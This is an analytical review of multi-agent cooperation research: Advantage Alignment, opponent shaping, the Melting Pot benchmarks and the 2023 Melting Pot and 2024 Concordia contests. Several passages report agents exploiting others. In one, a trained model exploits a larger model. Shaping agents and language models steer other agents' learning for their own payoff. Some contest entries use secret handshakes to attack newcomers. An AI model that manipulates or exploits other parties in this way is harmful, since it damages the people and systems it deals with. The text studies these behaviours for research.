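The two frozen players had very different preparation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Advantage Alignment. The Advantage Alignment agent had trained on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B had only a prompt and was set to reason little before answering. In one game that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic rather than about whether its partner was lying. More reasoning or some practice at the game might have closed part of the gap. The experiment does show that a small model can be trained to exploit a large, capable one.

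### Where the method breaks down

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split failed and ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy score of 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the reported average of 41.6 combines runs that cooperated well with runs that failed. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which eventually caused the agents to stop following instructions.

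The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split three times with the settings they had used for Qwen, and in all three runs its answers became malformed after around 400 steps. Better settings might help, but even with Qwen they chose a different strength β for each game: 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Agents turn greedy if β is too small, and if it is too large they can increase the added term by making their own results worse. Designers of prosocial rewards face a similar problem when choosing weights.

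Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards. A developer that trains both agents has this information, but rival companies would have to share it. After training, the agent acts only on its observations of the game.

All three games have two players. In the "with each other" results, an agent's partner is a copy from the same training run, so those results don't show whether agents from separate runs would cooperate. But the defectors were newcomers, since the agents had never trained with them.

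The method's earlier results with small networks are also in some doubt. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce several shaping methods before entering them in a tournament. They left out Advantage Alignment because it didn't pass their checks. They didn't test the language-model version.

### Shaping can serve exploitation

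An agent that can influence what others learn won't necessarily lead them towards mutual benefit. Lee and colleagues used a second learning process to discover an update rule, instead of writing one by hand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with this rule led an ordinary learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while itself cooperating in 16.4%. To check that the effect came from shaping, they replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy alone couldn't explain its earlier cooperation.

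Two agents with the discovered rule cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and pairs from different training runs behaved similarly. But much of their training was self-play, in which each agent was credited with the average of both agents' returns. This gave the two copies the same interests, so the result doesn't show that selfish shaping leads to cooperation by itself.

Language models can shape how other agents learn, either for their own gain or for mutual benefit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the models steered their opponents' learning towards outcomes that maximised the models' own payoff in some games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, they guided their partners towards outcomes that benefited both. A designer who changes the learning rule still has to check how the agent uses its influence.

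### Past selves or varied strangers

Weis and colleagues argue that explicit shaping is unnecessary. In their mixed pool, ordinary learners that had to work out whom they were playing learned to cooperate without any model of how others learn. Piche and colleagues also used the buffer to vary their agents' partners, so they could test whether this variety explained their own result. They removed one part of their method at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives average points per round in self-play.

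| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.38 | 41.34 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.72 | 42.12 |
| Without grouping games by random seed | 2.96 | 108.27 | 26.96 |
| Without the shaping term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.45 | 29.04 |

With the buffer of past selves but no shaping term, every run turned greedy, so the buffer couldn't produce cooperation on its own. The shaping term without the buffer was enough for cooperation in two games but not in Split No-Comm, so the buffer could still support cooperation.

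This setup gives an agent very different partners from those in the mixed pool, so the two results need not conflict. A buffer contains earlier versions of one selfish learner. These versions may differ in how greedy they are, but if none has learned to reward cooperation, playing them all teaches the agent that greed works. A pool of randomly drawn strategies is certain to include some that respond to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed those strategies and left only learners, their agents defected, as Piche and colleagues' agents did.

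The setups also differ in ways unrelated to partners. Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks from scratch, in games of 100 rounds. Piche and colleagues adapted a language model in games of ten rounds, which leave much less time to identify a partner and use that knowledge. Their splitting games are also harder to populate with random strategies, because a random player in Trust-and-Split would mostly send nonsense.

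Perhaps ordinary learners only need some reciprocating partners to learn cooperation. This would explain both results, since the mixed pool includes such partners by chance and Advantage Alignment trains them. The frozen-partner experiment supports this explanation, because ordinary learning was enough for a language model to learn cooperation once its partner already reciprocated.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same language model in the neutral-label Prisoner's Dilemma under four conditions, with and without the shaping term, and with either past selves or random fixed strategies as partners in half the games. They would run each condition with both ten-round and 100-round games, keeping the amount of training equal. If the model cooperates without the shaping term when it meets varied strategies, the learning rule isn't essential. If it does so only in the longer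 games, the time available to identify a partner matters. If it defects at both lengths, Weis and colleagues' result may depend on their small networks. Researchers could also check whether telling the model which partner it faces destroys cooperation, as it did in the original mixed pool.

A second stage could use Trust-and-Split, with a pool of frozen defectors, summed-reward cooperators and Advantage Alignment agents. Ordinary learners would train in this pool, then play each other and defectors from separate runs. If they cooperated with each other and protected themselves against the defectors, developers might need Advantage Alignment only to produce the first reciprocating partners, and could train later agents without access to other agents' rewards.

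## Do trained cooperators cooperate with unfamiliar co-players? The Melting Pot results

Prosocial rewards, varied training partners and opponent shaping can all produce agents that cooperate with one another. A high score among training partners can't show how those agents would treat a newcomer, because the partners learned together. Suppose two groups of agents each keep an orchard healthy by leaving the last apple in every patch. One group has learned to drive off anyone who takes it, while the other has never seen anyone take it. The two groups earn the same return on their own, but different returns once a greedy newcomer arrives.

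Image recognition researchers deal with a similar problem by testing a program on pictures that weren't in its training data. Building new test games for agents takes far more work than labelling pictures, but putting different co-players into an existing game is enough to create a new test. Leibo and colleagues used this idea to build Melting Pot, released in 2021.

Melting Pot's designers explain its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival brands. The cars have to work in both situations, with drivers they have never met, and the roads must still function if every car behaves the same way.

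### Substrates, background populations and scenarios

A substrate is the physical part of a game: its map, objects and rules. A background population is a set of agents reserved for testing. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

Developers can train their agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but never with the background population. They may let the agents see each other's rewards during training, although a policy that relies on this information will do badly in the test, where it is missing. In the test, the trained agents, called the focal population, play zero-shot, meaning without further training. They can adapt to a newcomer only by using what they remember of the current episode.

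Most scenarios use one of three modes:

- In **resident** mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In **visitor** mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. This often tests whether a visitor can recognise the local conventions and act accordingly.
- In **universalization** mode, copies of a single focal policy fill every place. There are no newcomers, but the test shows what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

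Some scenarios instead divide the places equally between the two populations.

Testers draw each focal player independently from the trained population, so the population can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose a population trained on Cleanup has two agents that clean and five that only eat, and a scenario has places for four focal players. The chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. The population will reliably do well only if its eaters can switch to cleaning when nobody else is doing it.

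### The score

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) × Σ Rᵢ,

where m is the number of focal players, Rᵢ is player i's expected return, and the sum runs over the focal players only.

If three focal players in an orchard average 12, 9 and 6 apples over many episodes, and two background players average 20 and 18, the focal per-capita return is (12 + 9 + 6)/3 = 9. This excludes the background players' average of 19, which Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring separately.

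Returns are much larger in some games than in others, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them in each scenario, setting the worst agent to 0 and the best to 1. If the worst agent in the invented orchard gets 3 and the best gets 15, a return of 9 becomes (9 − 3)/(15 − 3) = 0.5. The worst agent is often one that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", trained on the test scenario itself to maximise its own reward.

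### Making the newcomers

Background agents are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer first chooses a behaviour, such as cleaning the river only when others clean. The designer can then reward the agent directly for events in the game, such as each act of cleaning. This makes the learning problem easier than the one the focal agents face. If the designer can't specify the behaviour with a single reward, they train several simple behaviours and write a short script that switches between them.

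Background agents will also encounter unfamiliar agents in the test, so designers train them alongside some agents that are likely to resemble future focal agents. Finally, designers run 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents and reject any background agent that doesn't behave as intended.

This process can produce partners for testing a skill that no current agent has. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each walled orchard has two entrances, so two agents have to trust each other to guard one entrance each and to harvest with restraint. Existing algorithms struggled to learn this, so the designers penalised background agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each one learned to guard its own entrance and take apples only from its own half. This makes them reliable partners for a focal agent, although they have learned little more than to avoid crossing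 the line.

In the scenarios for Clean Up, Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup, the right response can depend heavily on the newcomers. In one, three focal agents join four altruists that do almost nothing but clean, and the focal agents do best by eating. In another, three of the seven players are newcomers that never clean. Other newcomers alternate between 250 steps of cleaning and 250 steps of eating. If they begin by eating, an agent that plays something like grim trigger will take them for defectors and never discover that they were about to clean.

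The hardest of these scenarios to interpret may be one with a single newcomer that cleans only while at least two other agents do. Two cleaners are usually enough to keep the river clean. But if one of two focal agents who are cleaning notices the newcomer has joined them and goes back to the apples, the newcomer stops too, and the remaining agent can't keep the river clean alone. The group therefore does best with three cleaners, one more than it needs.

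### The 2021 experiment

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. V-MPO was then among the best on many single-player benchmarks. OPRE was designed for multi-agent games and chooses among broad responses to what the other agents do. They also tested a reward-sharing version of each algorithm, in which every agent trained on the group's average return. They did not use this version in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero.

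For each algorithm and substrate, one group of agents trained for a billion steps per agent, with as many agents as the game had players. Since there was only one training run per combination, small differences between algorithms may be due to chance.

Reward-sharing agents did worse overall than selfish ones in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a shared reward can be hard to learn from, because it obscures which actions earned it and can lead to the lazy-agent problem. In some games they also found overfitting to training partners. In Stag Hunt, for example, some reward-sharing agents did well in self-play but poorly with newcomers. According to Leibo and colleagues, these agents had learned only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors could exploit them.

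The scores for Commons Harvest: Open, an orchard game for sixteen players, show how quickly cooperation can break down. The newcomers harvest greedily and often fire the beam that removes other players.

| Focal agents | Training partners only | 2 of 16 are newcomers | 6 of 16 are newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, shared reward | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, own reward | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
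| OPRE, shared reward | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Selfish agents strip the orchard whoever else is there, so newcomers barely affect their return. When all the co-players are training partners, selfish agents do worse than agents acting at random, and reward-sharing agents earn three to four times as much as selfish ones. But two greedy newcomers cut the reward-sharing agents' return by about two thirds, and with six, reward-sharing agents earn less than selfish ones.

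In the designers' intended solution, focal agents keep harvesting with restraint and fire the beam at newcomers that come too close to a patch. Reward-sharing agents have little reason to learn this defence when all their training partners show restraint.

### Three kinds of partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Some low scores have causes other than exploitation by defectors. In Melting Pot's 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items. When two players interact, the items they carry determine their moves, so a player with three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item plays 75% cooperation. The table gives the focal per-capita returns of A3C agents.

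| Players | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| 6 focal agents, 2 defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 6 focal agents, 2 constant cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| 1 focal agent, 7 constant cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 focal agent, 7 conditional cooperators | 52.3 | 8.7 |

The two defectors reduced the reward-sharing group's return from 20.0 to 6.3, which is the effect Leibo and colleagues describe. But when the two newcomers cooperated, the reward-sharing group still did better than the selfish one, so it kept at least some of its cooperation when playing with strangers.

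The largest gaps appeared when a single focal agent visited a cooperative population. The population had no dedicated defectors to exploit the reward-sharing visitor. The selfish visitor earned far more than it did at home by exploiting the cooperators. The conditional cooperators retaliated only after two defections, and then they defected against everyone.

It is less clear why the reward-sharing visitor earned only 5.7 among constant cooperators, compared with 20.0 among its training partners. One possibility is the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent that has always received a share of its partners' rewards may not have learned to seek out profitable interactions for itself. Leibo and colleagues mention this problem as a general weakness of reward sharing but don't test whether it explains this score.

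In Stag Hunt, the reward-sharing agents relied too much on others' cooperation. Among their training partners, A3C agents with shared rewards earned 26.0, about as much as the 29.8 earned by those with selfish rewards. Among seven agents that mostly hunted hare, a reward-sharing visitor earned 6.6, while a selfish visitor earned 28.6. The hare hunters had nothing to gain by exploiting the visitor, but a player that keeps preparing to hunt stag among them will earn little.

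### The exception: Clean Up

In Clean Up, only reward-sharing agents learned policies significantly better than random. When playing with their training partners, all three selfish groups scored zero, while the reward-sharing groups scored 36.9 (A3C), 72.8 (OPRE) and 188.6 (V-MPO).

The reward-sharing groups kept some of this advantage with newcomers. When four focal agents played with three newcomers that never cleaned, the reward-sharing groups scored between 3.5 and 28.4, while the selfish groups and an exploiter trained on that scenario scored zero. When six focal agents played with one newcomer that cleaned if somebody else did, reward-sharing V-MPO scored 250.5, compared with 65.8 for selfish V-MPO and 160.3 for the exploiter. A selfish exploiter's score is a poor estimate of the best possible score in this game, because a group of selfish agents doesn't do the cleaning that all of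 them need.

Selfish agents in the orchard get some apples before they strip it, but in Clean Up they get none unless somebody cleans. So an agent that cleans too readily can get fewer apples than the free-riders in its group but more than agents in a group where nobody cleans.

Even so, the reward-sharing groups depended heavily on their division of labour. V-MPO's return of 188.6 fell to 13.5 in universalization mode, where every player had the same policy. Drawing focal players at random from a population of specialists can cause the same problem, because the draw may leave some roles unfilled. Selfish agents can also depend on a division of labour. In a chemistry game where players must keep two cycles of reactions running, a group of selfish OPRE agents earned 237.9 with training partners and between 138.6 and 177.6 with newcomers, but only 1.5 when copies of one policy filled every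 place.

### What the newcomers earned

The focal per-capita return doesn't count anything that a focal agent gives to a newcomer, so Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' returns. On average, background players earned more alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish agents trained with the same algorithm. Reward sharing usually didn't make returns less equal among background players. The notable exception was Chicken, where background players earned much more on average, but not all of them found a reward-sharing partner to exploit.

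In the invented orchard, the focal agents averaged 9 apples each and the newcomers 19, for a total of 65. Suppose another focal population averages 11 and leaves the newcomers with 5 each. It gets a higher score, although the five players together eat only 43 apples. This changes the meaning of the central result, because a low score can mean either that newcomers destroyed what the focal agents were trying to preserve or that the focal agents helped the newcomers at their own expense.

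The background returns are evidence that the second explanation accounts for part of the gap. Reward-sharing agents often kept benefiting others outside their training group, but they didn't withhold those benefits from players that exploited them. They therefore didn't simply fail to cooperate with newcomers.

However, Leibo and colleagues left resident-mode scenarios out of this analysis because these contain too few background players. Both tests with newcomers in the open orchard are resident-mode, so the analysis doesn't show whether the greedy newcomers there gained as much as the focal agents lost. Reward-sharing agents were poor partners in the chemistry and cooking games, where they had never learned the skills they needed to help anyone.

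Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent must balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. The agents trained only on their own reward and those trained only on the group's reward lacked this flexibility in different ways.

### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, which let players in the same game have different abilities or interests. In one farming game, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green, but berries ripen fastest when everyone plants the same colour. When four focal players that prefer red join twelve newcomers that plant green, their best option is to plant green too.

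The new baselines use three training runs per substrate instead of one. Reward-sharing agents again did worse overall than selfish ones, but there were more exceptions. They did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and both the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

These exceptions include many of the suite's best-known social dilemmas. The overall average also covers contests and coordination problems, where reward sharing may hurt for reasons unrelated to how an agent treats a defector. The 2022 results therefore weaken any general claim that reward-sharing agents do badly with newcomers in social dilemmas.

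The reversal in Stag Hunt is especially notable because Leibo and colleagues had used that game to illustrate how reward-sharing agents overfit to their partners. We can't identify the cause because Agapiou and colleagues changed too much between versions. They added scenarios, included two-player versions of the matrix games and trained more agents for most of these. They also gave A3C and OPRE a component that keeps rewards on a similar scale during learning, which V-MPO already had in 2021.

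That component may also have changed the ranking of the algorithms. In 2021, V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB improved mainly because of the new component. An agent's score with newcomers thus depends partly on how well its algorithm learns the game, regardless of how cooperative the agent is.

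Agapiou and colleagues also warn that the rescaled scores can be misleading. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared successful by comparison, though none learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent did better than all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent newcomers.

Melting Pot presents its baselines, which were not carefully tuned, as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve. The results are several years old, so they are better evidence about the effects of particular training choices than about the limits of current agents.

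### Reciprocity against greedy newcomers

If reward-sharing agents fail because they can't withhold cooperation, agents trained to reciprocate should do better. Duque and colleagues tested their Advantage Alignment method on the Melting Pot 2.0 version of Commons Harvest: Open, in which five focal agents share an orchard with two greedy newcomers.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 across the two scenarios. PPO averaged 0.94 when it trained agents on their own rewards and 0.39 when it trained them on the sum of everyone's rewards. The best of the suite's own baselines also averaged 0.94. In recordings, the Advantage Alignment agents kept more apple patches alive for longer than either kind of PPO agent.

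The low score for summed rewards repeats the 2021 pattern. Duque and colleagues also found it in a two-player negotiation game, where agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but kept cooperating when selfish PPO agents exploited them. Language models trained on summed rewards later showed the same weakness.

The 1.63 result is strong evidence that agents can keep showing restraint when a minority is greedy, but it doesn't show that they cooperate with newcomers in general. It comes from the best of ten training runs, a selection rule that Duque and colleagues took from a 2023 Melting Pot contest, so a typical run may do worse. The five focal agents were also copies trained with the same method. They had to cooperate with each other while two strangers behaved badly, but the test didn't measure whether they could establish cooperation with a stranger willing to reciprocate.

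### Working out the newcomer's strategy

*Hypothetical Minds* gives an agent a more direct way to respond to different newcomers. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, without training it on the games. The model writes guesses about each co-player's strategy in ordinary language and uses each guess to predict what the co-player will do next. A correct prediction moves the guess's value V towards 1, and a wrong one moves it towards −1:

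new V = V + 0.3 × (result − V).

The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. If a guess starts at zero, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. If the co-player changes its behaviour, wrong predictions lower the value and the agent looks for a better guess.

The agent played 30 Melting Pot scenarios, including ten in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. It did better than every other method in five of those ten. With partners that play tit-for-tat, it cooperated consistently and forgave some defections, whereas other language-model agents got stuck in cycles of retaliation. With partners that defect at first but can be persuaded to cooperate, it defected until they started cooperating, then went back to cooperating itself.

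OPRE earned the most overall in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it made no such explicit guesses. *Hypothetical Minds* attributes this partly to movement. GPT-4 often crossed the map for items when others were closer, while OPRE collected them more efficiently. A Melting Pot score therefore reflects both how well an agent understands its partner and how well it moves. With only five episodes per scenario, small differences in these scores are uncertain.

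PPO agents trained by self-play did moderately well in the same tests when they shared a kitchen with a skilled partner. Their performance collapsed when the partner did almost nothing, because they had learned to do only their own half of the work.

### New partners and new games together

Agents can also practise with many different partners before the test. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) store past policies in a pool and draw co-players from it at random during training. The learner also keeps a record of what co-players did in similar situations. A second neural network uses that record to set part of the learner's policy, so the policy can change depending on the co-players.

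Wang, Jin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in Melting Pot, Overcooked and a set of StarCraft battles. In StarCraft, removing the random draws lowered the learner's win rate in unfamiliar situations from 82% to 52%. That supports training with varied co-players. But allies in a StarCraft battle share a goal, so the drop is little evidence of how an agent handles a partner that profits by defecting.

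Their test is broader than Melting Pot's original protocol because the game can change along with the co-players. This makes it more demanding, but a low score could come from an unfamiliar map as easily as from an unfamiliar partner. The learner's objective is also its team's total reward, whereas the original protocol scores focal players on their own returns, so a high score under one objective may not carry over to the other.

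More recent work also uses Melting Pot's games to compare how well algorithms train. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) presents a method that filters out the part of the agents' updates that makes their joint learning cycle. In Clean Up, the best version of this method reached a normalised return of 100%, compared with 86.2% for MAPPO, a widely used method that gives agents extra information during training. These scores are relative, with the best method in each game set to 100%. Results like these can show that agents have become better at a social dilemma, but they are evidence about cooperation with newcomers only if the agents being scored also play with a background population they never met in training.

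## Do the scores measure cooperation? Two contests and a reanalysis

A high Melting Pot score can mean that the focal agents cooperate with the newcomers and everyone does well. It can also mean that the focal agents exploit the newcomers, for instance by eating the apples that grow while the newcomers clean the river. Or the designer may know the game well enough to give the agents a plan that works whoever else is playing. Two contests show how hard it is to separate these explanations, because entrants could raise their scores in any of these ways.

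### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with more than 600 participants. Each team had to supply agents for four games: the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, the sixteen-player farming game with red and green berries, and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in walled rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls with a beam. They can also break into other rooms and permanently remove each other from the game.

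The organisers first tested entries on 22 public scenarios. They then created 51 new ones and kept the newcomers' details secret. For ten days, entrants could revise their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the new scenarios. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three of their submissions to run on all 51. Entrants had therefore received some feedback on about a quarter of the final test.

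The organisers rescaled the scores against the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines and averaged them across scenarios and games. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, which means they beat the best baseline.

The leading teams used very different methods. Two of the top six wrote rules by hand. A third trained its agents with PPO and designed new rewards for every game. In Clean Up, for example, it rewarded recent cleaners whenever anybody ate an apple. A fourth added up all the agents' rewards and used value decomposition to work out each agent's contribution. A fifth tried giving agents a random prosocial or antisocial "persona" in each episode, which resembles Baker's random preferences.

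Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as skill at reaching one's own goals while raising the group's total welfare, with many kinds of co-player. The contest score, however, counts only the focal agents' own returns. The organisers meant to account for the group's welfare by using only scenarios in which an agent can do well both for itself and for others. But in the same scenario, an agent may also be able to do well at others' expense. One of the public scenarios placed focal agents among unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player earns more by defecting.

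### The winning rules

The winning team, which called itself Marlshmallows, didn't use a learning algorithm. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game.

In Clean Up, its agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others eat apples for the rest of the episode. One cleaner leaves to eat if it has seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other does so if it has seen at least three. They return to cleaning when they run out of apples. This neatly solves the problem of drawing players at random from a population of specialists, since the agents take their roles from their places in the line each episode.

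In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents collect red items, which stand for defection, and take green ones only when they see no red. Once an agent has two items of either colour, the rules make it play the nearest available partner, regardless of how that partner has behaved.

The rules for Territory: Rooms use something like a secret handshake to identify newcomers. Each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treats any neighbour as a newcomer if it doesn't do the same. Agents that meet later fire the claiming beam once to identify themselves. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a newcomer, because each agent has only eight others to greet. From step 70, the agents break through walls to take more territory and attack any newcomers they can reach. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only newcomer and then shared the territory.

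Other teams had the same idea. One had its agents paint only the middle of each wall at first, so that they could recognise each other. Another thought the ideal policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It couldn't tell its own agents from the others by sight, so it trained them to cooperate with everybody. Several teams saw an advantage in treating newcomers worse than their own agents, which suggests that the scoring rule encouraged it.

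The newcomers' returns support the same conclusion. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the newcomers with low returns, and that the problem was worst among the hand-written entries. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and newcomers, but they hadn't planned for people writing rules to exploit it.

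Handshakes don't always harm newcomers. In one Clean Up scenario, the newcomers start cleaning when they see a focal agent clean. Some focal agents identified each other, cleaned just long enough to get the newcomers started, and then went to eat. Trivedi and colleagues don't regard this as necessarily antisocial. Everyone benefits from a clean river, though the newcomers do the cleaning, which earns no reward.

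The top two teams also owed their places to a few games and did very badly in others. The organisers concluded that ranking teams separately on each game would have prevented this, and that using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. They also found the final scenarios more similar to the public ones than they had intended. A team that writes rules by hand therefore gains almost as much from knowing the public scenarios as from being able to work out how strangers behave.

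### Inferring abilities from scores

An average score can't show why an entry did well. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by comparing how each entry performed in scenarios that did and didn't require particular cooperative abilities. All of them had also worked on the contest report.

Tešić and colleagues used a measurement layout, a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its scores and each task's demands. The organisers had tagged every scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues kept seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, acting as a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

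For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a "base chance" ρ that applies when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if demand j is present and λⱼ = ρ if it is absent.

Because the factors multiply, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. If an entry's scores drop sharply whenever a scenario requires reciprocity, the model gives that entry a low reciprocity estimate.

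The table compares an entry from the winning team with one from a lower-scoring team.

| Estimate | Team 1 | Team 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.760 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.651 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.733 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.419 | 0.737 |
| Acting as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.537 |

For a scenario that makes none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of 0.837⁷, or about 0.29, for team 1 and 0.760⁷, or about 0.15, for team 10. A small difference in base chance therefore doubles the expected score. If a scenario demands only reciprocity and convention following, team 1's expected score is 0.416 × 0.570 × 0.837⁵, or about 0.10. Team 10's is 0.651 × 0.733 × 0.760⁵, or about 0.12, so team 10 comes out slightly ahead despite being weaker overall.

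The same pattern appears more widely. High-scoring entries, including several that used learning rather than hand-written rules, had clearly higher base chances. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and dealing with prosocial newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between entries. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

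### How far to trust the ability profiles

The winner's code is an independent check on its profile, and the two agree in one respect, reciprocity. The code makes the agent prefer to defect whatever its partner has done, so the agent should struggle when a scenario demands reciprocity, and team 1's estimate for reciprocity is low.

The same code also shows a weakness in the method. The model infers abilities from the focal agents' returns, so it can't distinguish returns a visitor earned by fitting in from returns it earned by taking advantage of its hosts. Team 1's estimate for acting as a visitor is close to the maximum, but a defector can do very well as a visitor among cooperators, as the selfish agents did in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma. A measurement layout breaks the score down by type of scenario, but the score still doesn't measure how an agent treats others.

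The choice of demands is another difficulty. Of the 16 tags, partner choice, time pressure and ostracism marked exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also matched each other. Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each set. They also dropped every demand that wasn't associated with lower scores among the better entries, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This is sensible for a test of difficulty, but it partly predetermines the finding that good entries do best when the demands are absent. Because some demands were dropped, a scenario with none of the seven may still require some form of cooperation. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded tags might represent important abilities.

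Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, which makes their estimates imprecise. The plausible range for dealing with prosocial newcomers is 0.51 to 0.98 for team 10 and 0.30 to 0.55 for team 1. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to, so a low estimate for reciprocity could reflect poor play in one game where that demand is common.

For most entries, the layouts predicted held-out scores better than guessing the entry's average score did. They did about as well as linear regression and slightly worse than two more flexible methods, which predict scores without estimating abilities. For several entries, no method predicted well. Tešić and colleagues publish estimates for every entry but interpret only the profiles that explained more than 25% of the variation in held-out scores. An earlier version in the contest report, which covered eight entries and did include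 the games, had an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for guessing the average and 0.012 for the most accurate method.

These tests only check predictions about further episodes of contest scenarios, so they don't show whether an entry's profile would predict its behaviour in a different game. The winner's code, the recordings and the newcomers' returns are stronger evidence that it exploited newcomers than the ability estimates are.

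### The 2024 Concordia contest

A contest for language-model agents followed in 2024, with many of the same organisers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. Concordia is a text-based simulator. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model called the game master decides what happens.

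The organisers wanted scenarios that are "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent does well if, and only if, it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. They built five kinds of environment:

| Environment | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to meet at the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
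| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices in several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking |
| State Formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and must then contribute to it |

The background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, for which the organisers changed the times, places and numbers of players and brought in background players that the entrants hadn't met. They also included some uncooperative groups to check whether agents could protect themselves.

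Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. The organisers rescaled each score between the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in its scenario, and the average agent scored 0.426. Results varied widely between scenarios, and the average approached 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

The organisers ranked the agents using Elo ratings, which come from chess. An agent's rating depends on how often it does better than others and on how strong those others are. The leading agent, MegaMind, was rated 1588 and the baseline was rated 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 111 points higher than another should come out ahead about 65% of the time.

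The five leading finishers and the baseline then played with each other, and the order changed:

| Agent | First-stage rating | Cross-play rating |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 |
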